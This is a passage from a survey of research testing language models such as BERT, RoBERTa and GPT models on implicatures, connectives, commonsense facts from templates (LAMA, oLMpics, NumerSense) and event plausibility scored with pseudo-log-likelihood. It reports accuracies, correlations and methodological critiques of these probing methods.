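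Finally, Pandia and colleagues tested whether models prefer connectives that keep events in chronological order, as people seem to. The chronological choice is "after" in "___ the campaign finance laws changed, Albert ran for mayor", and "before" in "Albert ran for mayor ___ the campaign finance laws changed". The models preferred "after" at the start of 68% to 95% of sentences, but "before" in the middle of only 24% to 56%. They chose the chronological word in both positions in 20% to 41% of pairs, which the researchers call a weak tendency. However, they almost never chose the reverse order in both positions (at most about 2% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%). Their choices do lean toward chronological order, but perhaps only because "after" is more common at the start of a sentence.

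### Guards, waiters and office desks

Cong (2022), in *Psycholinguistic Diagnosis of Language Models' Commonsense Reasoning*, tested GPT-3 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with sentences from two experiments on people. The first set has 82 items and tests presuppositions, which are facts that a speaker takes for granted. "The guard spoke to him there" presupposes that the place has a guard, so it fits after "Seth went to jail" but not after "Seth went to a restaurant". By the last phrase, people in the original experiment had rejected about half of the implausible stories and still accepted 95% of the plausible ones.

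The other 168 items are about "some". "Some office buildings have desks and can become dusty" is odd because it suggests that other office buildings have no desks. Readers tend not to notice this problem in "Some office buildings have desks that are covered with dust". Even in the first version, only people with good scores on a communication questionnaire showed a brain response to the problem, so a model has no single human reaction to match.

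Cong found that DistilBERT had little difficulty with the presuppositions, while GPT-3 was roughly at chance on both sets. The scoring makes DistilBERT's result hard to interpret. The model passed a plausible story if the original place was among its top five words, and an implausible story if it was not. A program that listed five random words would therefore fail nearly all the plausible stories and pass nearly all the implausible ones, averaging about 50%. For the sentences with "some", Cong acknowledges that DistilBERT got credit for ranking the expected word ("some" or "all") in its top five even if it ranked the other one higher. She scored GPT-3 by the average log-probability of the words in a whole sentence, so the two models' scores are not comparable.

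Cong also checked whether simple word counts could identify the good sentences. In 70% of the items with "some", the nouns in the good sentence occur together more often than those in the bad one. The same is true of 50% of the presupposition items, so noun counts alone don't explain DistilBERT's success with guards and jails. This control is useful, but it only covers pairs of nouns that a simple count can capture.

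### Training models on implied meaning

Jeretič and colleagues trained BERT-large on MultiNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They then tested the model on IMPPRES, a set of more than 25,000 pairs that a program generated from linguists' templates. One kind of pair has "some" in one sentence and "not all" in the other. A reader who draws the implicature will conclude that "not all" follows from "some", while a strictly logical reader will choose "neither".

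On pairs with "some" and "all", BERT-large gave the pragmatic answer 55% of the time and the logical answer 36% of the time. It treated "or" and "and" as synonyms, and did the same with "good" and "excellent". It can't have drawn the implicature in those cases, because inferring "not excellent" from "good" requires knowing that "excellent" is the stronger word.

Three experts also checked 200 of the MultiNLI pairs. At least two agreed on an implicature in only 3 pairs, none involving "some". Jeretič and colleagues infer that BERT probably learned about "some" from filling blanks, and that the further training led it to treat implied meanings as valid conclusions. When Cong later trained DistilBERT on IMPPRES itself, its score on her sentences with "some" rose clearly and its score on the presuppositions fell slightly.

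Models may be able to score well on the presupposition part of IMPPRES by using a simple shortcut. Both "Jo's cat yawned" and "Did Jo's cat yawn?" presuppose that Jo has a cat. BERT-large usually recognized that the presupposition survives in the question, but so did a simple model that ignores word order. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that a model can often succeed just by detecting the word or phrase that triggers the presupposition, wherever it occurs.

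Schuster, Chen and Degen (2019), in *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences*, studied how strongly "some" suggests "not all" in 1,362 remarks from telephone conversations. People rated the suggestion 5.8 out of 7 for "I've seen some of them on repeats", but only 1.4 for "That would take some planning". The researchers trained a second network to predict the ratings from the word representations of an unchanged BERT-large. On 408 new remarks, its predictions correlated at .78 with the human ratings. The network had learned, for example, that "some of the" makes the inference stronger than "some" alone.

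Giving the network the ten preceding remarks did not improve its predictions, although people use this context. When Schuster and colleagues collected new ratings without those remarks, the ratings correlated only .68 with the original ones and fell closer to the middle of the scale. The network had learned which wording usually goes with a strong inference, but it did not make good use of the conversation.

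Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, found a similar limit when they trained BERT-large to judge whether an event in a sentence happened. People had rated the events from −3 (it didn't happen) to 3 (it did). On six of the seven datasets, BERT's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about .86 to .91. It tended to err where the context overrides the usual meaning of a phrase. In one example, the speaker was convinced that some people would turn up at a house in Soho, "but it appears I was mistaken". People rated their arrival −2, but BERT rated it 0.98, close to its average for sentences with "convinced". Of the 55 largest errors in one dataset, 34 involved context that showed whether the event had happened.

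BERT can succeed after labeled training and still fail on connectives, because the two methods test different things. Pandia and colleagues tested BERT when it had learned only to fill blanks. Schuster and colleagues showed that another network, given 954 rated examples, can learn to predict an inference from BERT's representations. BERT could contain the information needed for that prediction and still put "and" in every blank. Similarly, Kassner and Schütze found that BERT could learn to classify negated sentences that it could not complete correctly. The result for "some" in IMPPRES is better evidence of what BERT learned from its original training, because MultiNLI contains so few implicatures. But Jiang and de Marneffe suspect that surface patterns could explain even that success.

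### Tests of newer models

Most tests of recent models ask the model a question instead of measuring the probabilities it assigns to words in a blank. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of scalar diversity, compares the two methods because a model's answer to a prompt may not reflect what it has learned about language.

*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) came closest to repeating the newspaper test. Models saw two neighboring stretches of text with no connective between them and had to supply the one a person would add, or answer that none fits. On 500 English items, GPT-5 matched the expected answer 21.2% of the time, and 24.4% after seeing a few examples. The much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 21.0% and 24.4%. GPT-5 should have a clear lead if the test measured only understanding, so the low scores may largely reflect how many connectives would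 fit.

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by supplying the connective and asking what it implies about invented things. Because the words are invented, models can't get the answer from what they know about the world, as BERT could with opticians and glasses. For example, "Even though I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer feps to geks" implies that feps are leafy vegetables, because otherwise there would be no reason for "even though". The researchers put 8,880 such questions to 17 open models. The models generally did better than guessing when the connective expressed a cause or an order in time, but stayed at chance on concessions like this one. Training models to reason step by step helped with most connectives, but concessions remained difficult. The rarity of these connectives in web text didn't explain the results.

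*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested cancellation with the human comparison that the "and then" test lacked. In one item, Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. This suggests that Bo could buy them, until Aya adds that Cai must have found someone by now. A model passes the combined test if it accepts the suggestion at first and gives it a lower probability after the cancellation.

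| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion, short written dialogues | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Suggestion, real telephone calls | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Suggestion and cancellation, short written dialogues | 90% | 76% (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |
| Suggestion and cancellation, real telephone calls | 72% | 40% (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |

The comparison is rough because people rated likelihood on a seven-point scale while models chose between "true" and "false", but the gap on telephone calls is still large. In a control version, the speaker explicitly denied the suggestion after a phrase such as "in fact" or "actually", which removes the ambiguity in Pandia and colleagues' items. The models did better on this version, but in most cases still missed some cancellations.

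Several models matched people on whether "some" implies "not all". However, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted every "not all" statement even when they hadn't seen the sentence with "some". A statement like "Not all places tax them" is likely to be true of most things, so a perfect score doesn't show that a model inferred it from what the speaker said.

People and models can also agree on the direction of an inference but differ on its strength. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports average human ratings of 2.07 for sentences with "even" and 4.31 for sentences with "only", compared with 1.41 and 5.00 for the language model.

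Longer reasoning can make models less likely to draw an implicature. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the IMPPRES sentences to ask models what a speaker believes, with little or no reasoning and then with more. In 30 of 40 open models, more reasoning significantly reduced how often the model took "some" to mean "not all" or "or" to mean "not both". For GPT-5, the rate fell by about 20 percentage points for each word. DeepSeek-V4 became more likely to take "some" to mean "not all", and the direction of the change for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the answer format.

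To see when the change happens, Kou and colleagues interrupted the models' written reasoning at different points and asked for an answer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gave "some" its everyday reading of "not all" in 35.8% of cases with no reasoning, 52.0% after the first 128 tokens, and 1.1% at the end. The final answer isn't a logical mistake, because "some" is literally compatible with "all". A test that accepts only "not all" would therefore score this change of interpretation as a loss of ability. Several of the same models understood indirect answers better after more reasoning, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to a question about fingerprints.

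## Everyday facts tested with template sentences

Databases of everyday facts can supply far more test items than experiments on human readers. A researcher can take a stored fact, such as that ravens can fly, and turn it into a sentence with one word hidden ("Ravens can ___"). This produces thousands of blanks with little effort, but researchers usually don't ask people how they would fill them.

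### From a stored fact to a blank

The best-known test of this kind is LAMA, which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* Kassner and Schütze altered its sentences to make their negated and misprimed versions. LAMA's commonsense part comes from ConceptNet, a database that links everyday concepts through relations such as "used for" and "causes". ConceptNet grew out of a collection of commonsense statements. For each fact, Petroni and colleagues found a statement in that collection containing both linked words, then hid the second word. They kept only facts whose hidden word is a single token, which left 11,458 facts and 16 relations.

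BERT-base's top-1 accuracy on these facts is 15.6%, and BERT-large's is 19.2%. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would get 4.8%.

BERT-large therefore misses four facts out of five, but many of the answers counted as misses are acceptable. Petroni and colleagues print ten randomly chosen examples, and the model's first choice matches the database in only one, "Ravens can fly". Its other first choices include that a pond is for "swimming" (the database has "fish"), birds have "wings" ("feathers"), and skills can be "acquired" ("taught"). The only clear error is the prediction that a joke would make you want to "cry". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) raises the same objection, noting that birds have both legs and eyes.

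Petroni and colleagues warn that correct answers about birthplaces may also come from word association alone. The warning applies equally to answers about ravens and flying.

### Adding clues until one answer fits

In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) hid the subject of each sentence and added clues to narrow the range of good answers. They took the clues from feature norms, published lists of the properties people name when asked to describe something. For "A ___ has fur", RoBERTa-large's top three predictions are "dog", "cat" and "fox". Adding that the animal is big and has claws changes them to "cat", "bear" and "lion". With eight properties, including that it is brown and lives in woods, "bear" comes first.

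The researchers did this for 266 concepts, with up to ten properties each, and scored the models by mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts and $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the expected word in the model's list for prompt $i$. A first place counts 1, a second place ½ and a tenth place 0.1. RoBERTa-large scored .23 with one property. With ten, both sizes of BERT and RoBERTa scored between .5 and .85. RoBERTa-large scored higher with four properties than any of the others did with ten.

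Perceptual clues, such as having fur, helped the models less than facts about what a thing does or where it is found. This may be because text contains little about how things look. But perceptual properties also narrow the choice less, because the average one in the norms belongs to about six concepts, compared with three for the other properties.

Weir and colleagues also reversed the task and asked for the properties. When people described what a bear has, 27 wrote "fur", 15 "claws" and 11 "teeth". For "Everyone knows that a bear has ___", RoBERTa-large gives "teeth" a probability of .36, "claws" .18 and "eyes" .05, but "fur" is not among its top five. Among the properties people named, the correlation between how many people named a property and the probability a model gave it was only .06 to .39, depending on the model and the relation.

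The models' answers can be true despite these low correlations. People asked to describe a bear mention what distinguishes it from other things, so they leave out its eyes. The models had no such instructions.

### Comparing ages and sizes

Offering a fixed choice also avoids the problem of several good answers. Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) did this in *oLMpics*, a set of eight reasoning tasks, six of which need no further training of the model. A program fills a template with numbers or nouns, and the model is right if it gives the correct option the highest probability. In *Life after BERT*, Lialin and colleagues reran these tasks on their 29 models. The human scores below come from two of the oLMpics researchers, and the baseline always gives the most common correct answer.

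| Task | Options | People | Baseline | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | T5-xl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people is older | 2 | 100% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Which of two objects is larger | 2 | 100% | 50.6% | 52.4% | 87.4% | 90.0% |
| "It was ___ hot, it was really cold" ("not" or "really") | 2 | 90% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| What a ferry and a biplane both are | 3 | 85% | 34.0% | 53.9% | 45.4% | 41.2% |
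| Which of three people is oldest | 3 | 100% | 34.0% | 33.8% | 28.0% | 34.4% |
| Whether a chicken never, rarely, sometimes, often or always has horns | 5 | 91% | 36.1% | 22.5% | 13.5% | 20.4% |

Talmor and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large's 98.6% accuracy on ages depends on the numbers being typical ages, rather than on a general skill at comparing numbers. The model also did fairly well (76%) when the sentence gave birth years, where the larger number belongs to the younger person. But when the researchers put numbers such as 21 and 35 into the birth-year sentence, its accuracy fell to 12% because it treated them as ages. When they put birth years into the age sentence, it always chose "older".

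The results for object size have a similar weakness. Talmor and colleagues print RoBERTa-large's answers for eight objects, from a nail to the sun, with every pair compared in both orders. The model gets 47 of the 56 comparisons right (84%). But in 9 of the 28 pairs it gives the same answer in both orders, answering, for example, that an airplane is larger than a city and that a city is larger than an airplane. It therefore gets only 68% of the pairs right in both orders. Its wrong answers include that a table, a house, an airplane and a city are each larger than the sun.

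None of the 29 models does much better than the baseline at finding the oldest of three people. A typical item is "When comparing a 23, a 38 and a 31 year old, the ___ is oldest", with the options "first", "second" and "third". Eight models score exactly 34.0%, the score a program would get by always choosing the same option. Lialin and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they suggest that existing training methods can't teach this skill, since their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters. Most of the models also reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy after training on examples, which shows that the networks can learn the task, though not that they had the skill beforehand.

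The "always or never" result is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five words. A model can score that low only by systematically favoring wrong options. In the training portion of this set, "rarely" is right 10% of the time and "often" 7%, so a tendency to choose those two words could explain RoBERTa-large's 13.5%. Talmor and colleagues' summary must list this task among RoBERTa's successes by mistake, because it scored 14% in their own results. Further training raised the models' accuracy to between 53% and 57%. A simple network with ready-made word vectors reached 56%, so the models' original training seems to have contributed little.

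### How many legs a bird has

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2020) named their paper *Birds have four legs?!* after BERT-large's answer to "A bird usually has ___ legs". Their test, NumerSense, contains 1,131 sentences about facts such as the number of days in a week. A model gets a sentence right if it ranks the correct number above eleven other options, including "no".

BERT-large got 37.6% right and RoBERTa-large 45.9%. Further training on similar sentences raised RoBERTa-large to 54.1%. Three people answered a sample of 300 items without looking anything up, and their majority answer was right 89.7% of the time.

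The researchers then added an adjective to the sentences, which should not change the answers. In one sentence about wheels, inserting "round" changed BERT's answer from "four" to "two". They report accuracy only for the original and altered sentences combined. Subtracting the results for the original sentences gives an accuracy on the altered ones of about 21% for BERT-large and 30% for RoBERTa-large.

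To find out why BERT-large answered that birds have four legs, Lin and colleagues replaced "bird" with 1,000 random words. On average, the model gave "four" a probability of 39.3% and "two" 18.3%. Animals and furniture often have four legs, so "four" is a good guess when the subject is unknown.

### Answers that come from the template

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured this effect in the encyclopedic part of LAMA, where all the facts about one relation share a template, such as "X was born in ___". On average, the five most frequent answers cover 48% of the facts for a relation. The researchers built a second set with the same 41 relations but made every answer to a relation equally common, so the top five cover less than 8%.

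BERT-large's answers were hardly more varied on the new set than on LAMA. Its five most frequent answers made up 52% of its responses, down from 58%, and its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, as in "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the model's answers with and without the subject correlated above .6. They call this "guided guessing", meaning that the template determines which answers are likely and the subject moderately influences the choice.

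The subject must still affect the model's answers, because giving the same answer every time would score only 1.7% on the new set. Part of the fall in accuracy could also come from obscure answers, which are more common in a set with evenly spread answers. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT does better when its training text mentions the answer often.

LAMA's commonsense part is less exposed to this problem, since its sentences come from a collection of statements rather than one template per relation. Always giving the most common answer gets a quarter of BERT-large's score there, compared with about two thirds in the encyclopedic part. But shorter templates can still influence the answer more than the concept does. Weir and colleagues found that both sizes of BERT complete "made of" with "wood" for nearly every concept, and BERT-base does so even for socks.

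### One fact in several wordings

A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer when the question changes only in wording. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, using 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, a model should complete "Seinfeld premiered on ___" and "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" with the same television network. The models could choose only among answers of the right kind.

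| Result | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with LAMA's wording | 48.1% | 43.2% | 23.1% |
| Right with at least one wording | 65.7% | 60.1% | 23.2% |
| Right with every wording | 29.5% | 22.5% | 23.1% |
| Same answer to two wordings | 61.1% | 56.3% | 100% |

For more than a third of the facts, whether BERT-large gives the right answer depends on how the researcher words the prompt. Consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge, because a program that ignores the subject is perfectly consistent (last column).

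Petroni and colleagues expected wording to matter, and called their scores a lower bound on what a model knows. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "Obama is a ___ by profession", which is less clear than "Obama worked as a ___". In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) collected alternative wordings automatically, partly from sentences that mention both the subject and the answer. Wordings found in text raised BERT-large's accuracy on LAMA's encyclopedic facts from 30.4% to 39.5%.

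Cao and colleagues object that many of these wordings do better only because their usual answers match the common answers in the test. They compared the two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they become more different. Wordings with a smaller divergence were more accurate. For the place where somebody worked, "X was born in ___" scored 40.3% and "X used to work in ___" only 11.0%, although the first sentence is about where somebody was born.

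Other cases support Jiang and colleagues. The original wording for citizenship, "X is ___ citizen", is ungrammatical and scored 0%, so a grammatical version could well reveal knowledge that the original hid. A low score with one template is weak evidence of ignorance, but it isn't a true lower bound on what a model knows, because a template can also make the model look better informed than it is. We also can't count a fact as known whenever one of nine wordings succeeds, since even random guessing improves with more attempts. It would be fairer to choose the wording using one set of facts, then test it on other facts with evenly spread answers.

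Adding a few words to a template can matter as much as the choice of verb. RoBERTa-large scored .317 out of 1 for matching people's answers to sentences like "Everyone knows that a bear has ___". Without "Everyone knows that", its score fell by nearly .3. Weir and colleagues point out that "has" can also begin a phrase like "has arrived", and the added words may have made that reading less likely.

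Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) cites evidence that larger models are more robust to changes in the prompt but still unstable on complex reasoning. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) compares the right answer with difficult and random alternatives to separate precise knowledge from shallow cues. It also cites a 2025 finding that recall, shortcuts and guesswork activate different mechanisms in a model, so the same correct answer can have different causes.

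Asking direct questions instead does not clearly solve the problem. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) favors fill-in-the-blank tests because fluency and style affect question-answering scores. But in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), Pasternak found that some larger models did much better on how emphasis changes a sentence's meaning when he asked them directly than when he measured their word probabilities.

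### What people leave unsaid

People rarely write down what everybody knows. A news story reports a murder but doesn't mention that the witnesses were breathing. Researchers call this reporting bias, and it could distort what any model learns about the world from text.

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared how often people do various things, according to US statistics, with the probabilities that models give the corresponding verbs in sentences like "The person is ___". They also counted the verbs in a large collection of web text. The verb counts diverged from the real-life frequencies by 2.94, on the same measure that Cao and colleagues used. RoBERTa-large diverged by 3.08, and BERT-large and GPT-2 by 3.77. The models gave better estimates than the verb counts for some common actions, such as blinking and eating, but worse ones for thinking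 and breathing. They also overestimated rare events like dying, and BERT-large's most probable verb after "The person is" was "killed".

RoBERTa-large completes "Cats usually drink ___" with "coffee", which Talmor and colleagues attribute to how often people in its training text drink coffee. This result shows that a word's probability in a sentence is a poor measure of how often the event happens. It doesn't show that the training failed, since a model trained to restore missing words should reproduce what people write. Talmor and colleagues suspect that reporting bias also contributes to the failures on "always or never", since people have little reason to write that a rhinoceros never has fur.

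The bias can affect which events a model predicts next, since water flowing normally from a faucet is more likely in a kitchen than in a story. Given "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," one version of GPT-2 continued with water gushing out of the sink. When the researchers used a different method of choosing words, it continued with the man's blood spraying everywhere.

Shwartz and Choi also hid color words in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. BERT-large correctly predicted 56.4% of the hidden words, and 70.1% after further training on more than a million similar sentences. For "The ___ banana is tasty", "yellow" was not among the model's top three colors before or after this training. After it, the model's first choice was "green", the color that the Wikipedia sentences most often give for bananas.

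## Likely, unlikely and impossible events compared as whole sentences

"The teacher bought the laptop" describes an ordinary event, and "The laptop bought the teacher" describes an impossible one. A researcher who uses a single blank to test whether BERT can tell them apart has to choose which word to hide, and the result may depend on that choice. For example, if the last word is hidden, the test compares "laptop" with "teacher", and BERT may prefer one only because that word is more common. Scoring each whole sentence avoids this choice and lets every word contribute to the result.

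### Adding up the words

A left-to-right model gives a sentence $W$ of $n$ tokens a log-probability by adding up its predictions from beginning to end:

$$\log P(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This sum doesn't work for a masked model, which predicts each token from the words on both sides. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, studied a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The researcher hides one token, records the log-probability that the model gives to the original token, puts it back, and moves on to the next:

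$$\text{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

Here $W_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence with only token $t$ hidden. The model processes a seven-token sentence seven times, once with each token hidden. Every term is negative or zero, so better scores are closer to zero.

The result is only a "pseudo" likelihood because the model predicts each word using the rest of the sentence. In "fish and chips", it uses "fish" to predict "chips" and "chips" to predict "fish", so the association between them counts twice. A left-to-right model counts it once, when it reaches "chips". The score is still useful for comparing similar sentences. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that test grammar, Salazar and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa scored up to 3.9 percentage points higher than GPT-2.

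### Why rare words score too well

Double counting becomes a serious problem when the model's vocabulary splits a word into pieces. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". Once two of these pieces are visible, the third is easy to guess, even if nothing else in the sentence suggests a souvenir.

Suppose a model splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and gives each piece a probability of .9 when it can see the other two. The log-probabilities add up to −0.32, the same as for a one-piece word with a probability of .73. Suppose the same model also gives "so" a probability of .001 when all three pieces are hidden, "uven" .2 after seeing "so", and "ir" .95 after seeing both. The sum is then −8.57, a probability of about .0002. These numbers are invented, but they show how scoring each piece with the others visible can make a surprising word look expected.

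Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, corrected the score by hiding the target piece together with all the later pieces of the same word:

$$\text{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(S) = \sum_{w} \sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P\left(s_{w,t} \mid S \text{ without } s_{w,t}, s_{w,t+1}, \dots, s_{w,|w|}\right)$$

Here $s_{w,t}$ is piece $t$ of word $w$, and $|w|$ is the number of pieces in the word. The model's input still contains the earlier pieces of the word and all the other words in the sentence, including later ones. For a one-piece word, the formula gives the same result as before.

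On a set of short sentences about events, the original method tended to give better scores to sentences with more tokens, although each additional token should normally make a sentence less probable. The correction reversed this tendency and brought BERT's scores much closer to GPT-2's. Another option, hiding all the pieces of a word at once, penalized words like "carnivore" too heavily.

The correction makes little difference on BLiMP, where it raised BERT-large from 84.8% to 85.0% and RoBERTa-base from 85.4% to 86.7%. It matters more for the event sentences, where BERT splits about a fifth of the words into pieces. If a word's pieces predict one another, the word's score will hardly change when it switches from the doer of an action to the one acted on, and the test won't detect whatever the model knows about those roles.

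### Impossible laptops and unlikely nannies

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) applied the corrected score to BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. It also tested the left-to-right models GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT (30 billion parameters). The test used 1,215 pairs of sentences from three sets. The largest set has 782 pairs, made from 391 items in both active and passive versions, and the other two have 395 and 38 pairs.

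The main comparison uses active sentences from the largest set. In 128 pairs, a person or animal acts on a thing, and swapping the two usually makes the event impossible, as with the teacher and the laptop. In another 129, both participants are people or animals, and the swap makes the event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The remaining 134 pairs are controls that are plausible in both orders, such as a cheerleader and a quarterback kissing. The two sentences in each pair contain the same words, so a model has to use word order to tell them apart.

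People rated each sentence's plausibility from 1 to 7, with an average of about 23 ratings per sentence. The researchers counted people as correct on a pair if their average rating was higher for the plausible sentence, and a model as correct if its score was higher for that sentence.

They also tested four simpler programs. The strongest, the Structured Distributional Model, uses statistics about which nouns occur as subjects and objects of which verbs. "Thematic fit" compares the object of a sentence with typical objects for its subject and verb. A third program measures only how strongly each noun is associated with the verb in its grammatical role. TinyLSTM is a small left-to-right network trained on a million words. Three of the programs' scores in the last column are calculated from the published differences between the columns.

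| Preference accuracy | Possible against impossible | Likely against unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | .95 |
| BERT-large | .95 | .77 |
| RoBERTa-large | .98 | .78 |
| GPT-2 | .95 | .74 |
| GPT-J | .93 | .75 |
| MPT | .97 | .84 |
| Structured Distributional Model | .90 | about .49 |
| TinyLSTM | .80 | about .50 |
| Thematic fit | .73 | .62 |
| Verb and noun association | .66 | about .56 |

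BERT scores .95 on the impossible events, or about 122 of 128 pairs, but the Structured Distributional Model gets about 115 right using statistics about nouns and verbs. Most of these pairs therefore require little more than knowing that teachers often buy things and laptops don't. On the unlikely events, the Structured Distributional Model does no better than guessing, while BERT gets about 99 of 129 pairs right. BERT's lower score on the unlikely events is thus better evidence that it has learned something about events beyond these simple associations.

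The human scores are also a demanding standard. They are averages over many people, which removes most individual errors. For the largest set, Kauf and colleagues also excluded participants whose ratings for the possible and impossible sentences differed by less than one point, so the perfect score on those pairs partly reflects this exclusion. People rated plausibility, whereas the models' scores measure how well the words fit together. Even so, the gap between people and the two masked models on the unlikely events is probably too large for these differences to explain.

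Some of the models' errors concern familiar roles. At most two of the five models preferred "The principal scolded the child" to the reverse, and only one preferred "The craftsman taught the trainee". Other errors are more excusable, because people slightly preferred "The dentist assisted the orderly" to the version the researchers had labeled plausible, and the same happened with six other pairs.

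### What separates the easy pairs from the hard ones

The results suggest that models rule out impossible events more easily than they recognize unlikely ones. But the two groups of pairs also differ in other ways. In most of the impossible sentences, the doer is an inanimate thing. The unlikely sentences contain slightly rarer words, and people see a smaller difference between the two sentences in the unlikely pairs. Kauf and colleagues used their other two sets to examine whether these differences explain the results.

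In the set of 395 pairs, a person always acts on a thing, and only the thing changes, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The atypical sentence still describes a possible event. In the set of 38, both participants are people or animals, as in "The cop is arresting the criminal" and its reverse, but people find the difference between the two sentences very clear. The last column of the table gives the average difference between people's ratings of the two sentences in a pair, rescaled so that the largest possible difference is 1.

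| Example | Pairs | People | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and laptop | 128 | 1.00 | .95 | .98 | .78 |
| Cop and criminal | 38 | 1.00 | .89 | .79 | .76 |
| Actor winning an award or a battle | 395 | .99 | .86 | .91 | .55 |
| Nanny and boy | 129 | .95 | .77 | .78 | .38 |

Both masked models do worse on the sentences about awards and battles than on those about laptops, although all of these sentences pair a person with a thing. The kinds of participants therefore can't fully explain the gap. Word frequency can't fully explain it either, because the words in both additional sets are more common on average than those in the sentences about people and things.

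BERT's accuracy may still depend on how clear the difference between the two events is to people. It falls in the same order as the difference in ratings, from the laptop pairs to the nanny pairs. BERT gets about 34 of the 38 pairs about cops and criminals right, which is compatible with a long-run accuracy from about 76% to 96%, so its .95 on the impossible events might not reflect any advantage from impossibility itself. RoBERTa does not follow this pattern, because it gets only about 30 of the 38 right although people find these pairs almost as clear as the impossible ones. The evidence that impossibility itself matters is therefore stronger for RoBERTa than for BERT.

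Even RoBERTa was tested mostly on impossible sentences that break a selectional restriction, which is a verb's requirement for certain kinds of nouns. The verb "buy", for example, requires a doer that can act. Kauf and colleagues suggest that models can learn these restrictions from text, and propose further tests with events that are impossible for other reasons, such as "She gave birth to her mother". A woman can give birth and a person can be born, so knowing which kinds of nouns fit the verb would not be enough to identify this event as impossible.

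They also suggest that reporting bias makes unlikely events harder for the models, since people write about unusual events but hardly ever about impossible ones, such as a laptop buying a teacher. If so, a model could learn to give impossible events low scores without learning how often possible events happen.

The errors on the 395 pairs also suggest that the models followed common phrases, such as "hit the ball" and "drank the beer", without taking enough account of who was acting. All five models preferred "The policeman hit the ball" to "The policeman hit the demonstrator", and "The child drank the beer" to "The child drank the coke". A policeman can hit a ball, but people rated the sentence about the demonstrator as clearly more typical.

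### The same event in other words

If a model's scores reflect knowledge of events, sentences that describe the same event in different words should get similar scores. The plausible event about the teacher, for example, can also be written as "The laptop was bought by the teacher" or "The instructor purchased the computer". Kauf and colleagues measured how closely the scores for such versions correlated.

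| Correlation between versions | People | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active and passive | .96 | .93 | between .79 and .93 |
| Original and synonyms | .90 | .27 | .56 |

BERT's correlation of .93 between active and passive sentences does not by itself show that it recognizes the same event in both, because the sentences share their main words and BERT's scores depend heavily on words. For the pairs with two people or animals, its scores for the likely and unlikely versions correlate at .95, although these describe different events. Even a model that ignored who did what would therefore be expected to produce a high correlation between active and passive sentences.

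Accuracy on the passive sentences is better evidence. The models preferred the plausible passive sentence about as often as the plausible active one, even though the doer comes last in the passive. A program that always treated the first noun as the doer would have preferred the implausible sentence "The teacher was bought by the laptop".

The low correlation for synonyms is also hard to interpret. "Instructor" and "purchased" are less common than "teacher" and "bought", so a sentence's score should change even if the model treats the events as the same. A more direct test would check whether the plausible sentence still scores better than the implausible one after the words change. The correlations do show that a single sentence's score is a poor measure of plausibility, since a sentence about an unlikely event can score better than one about a likely event because its words are more common.

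On a common scale from 0 to 1, making an event with two people or animals unlikely lowers human ratings by .38, but BERT's scores by only .04 and RoBERTa's by .07. Comparing matched pairs reveals these small effects because most other influences are the same in both sentences.

### What one blank can miss

In a supplementary analysis, Kauf and colleagues compared whole-sentence scores with predictions of the last word and of the verb. For both masked models, the whole-sentence score was the more reliable indicator of event knowledge.

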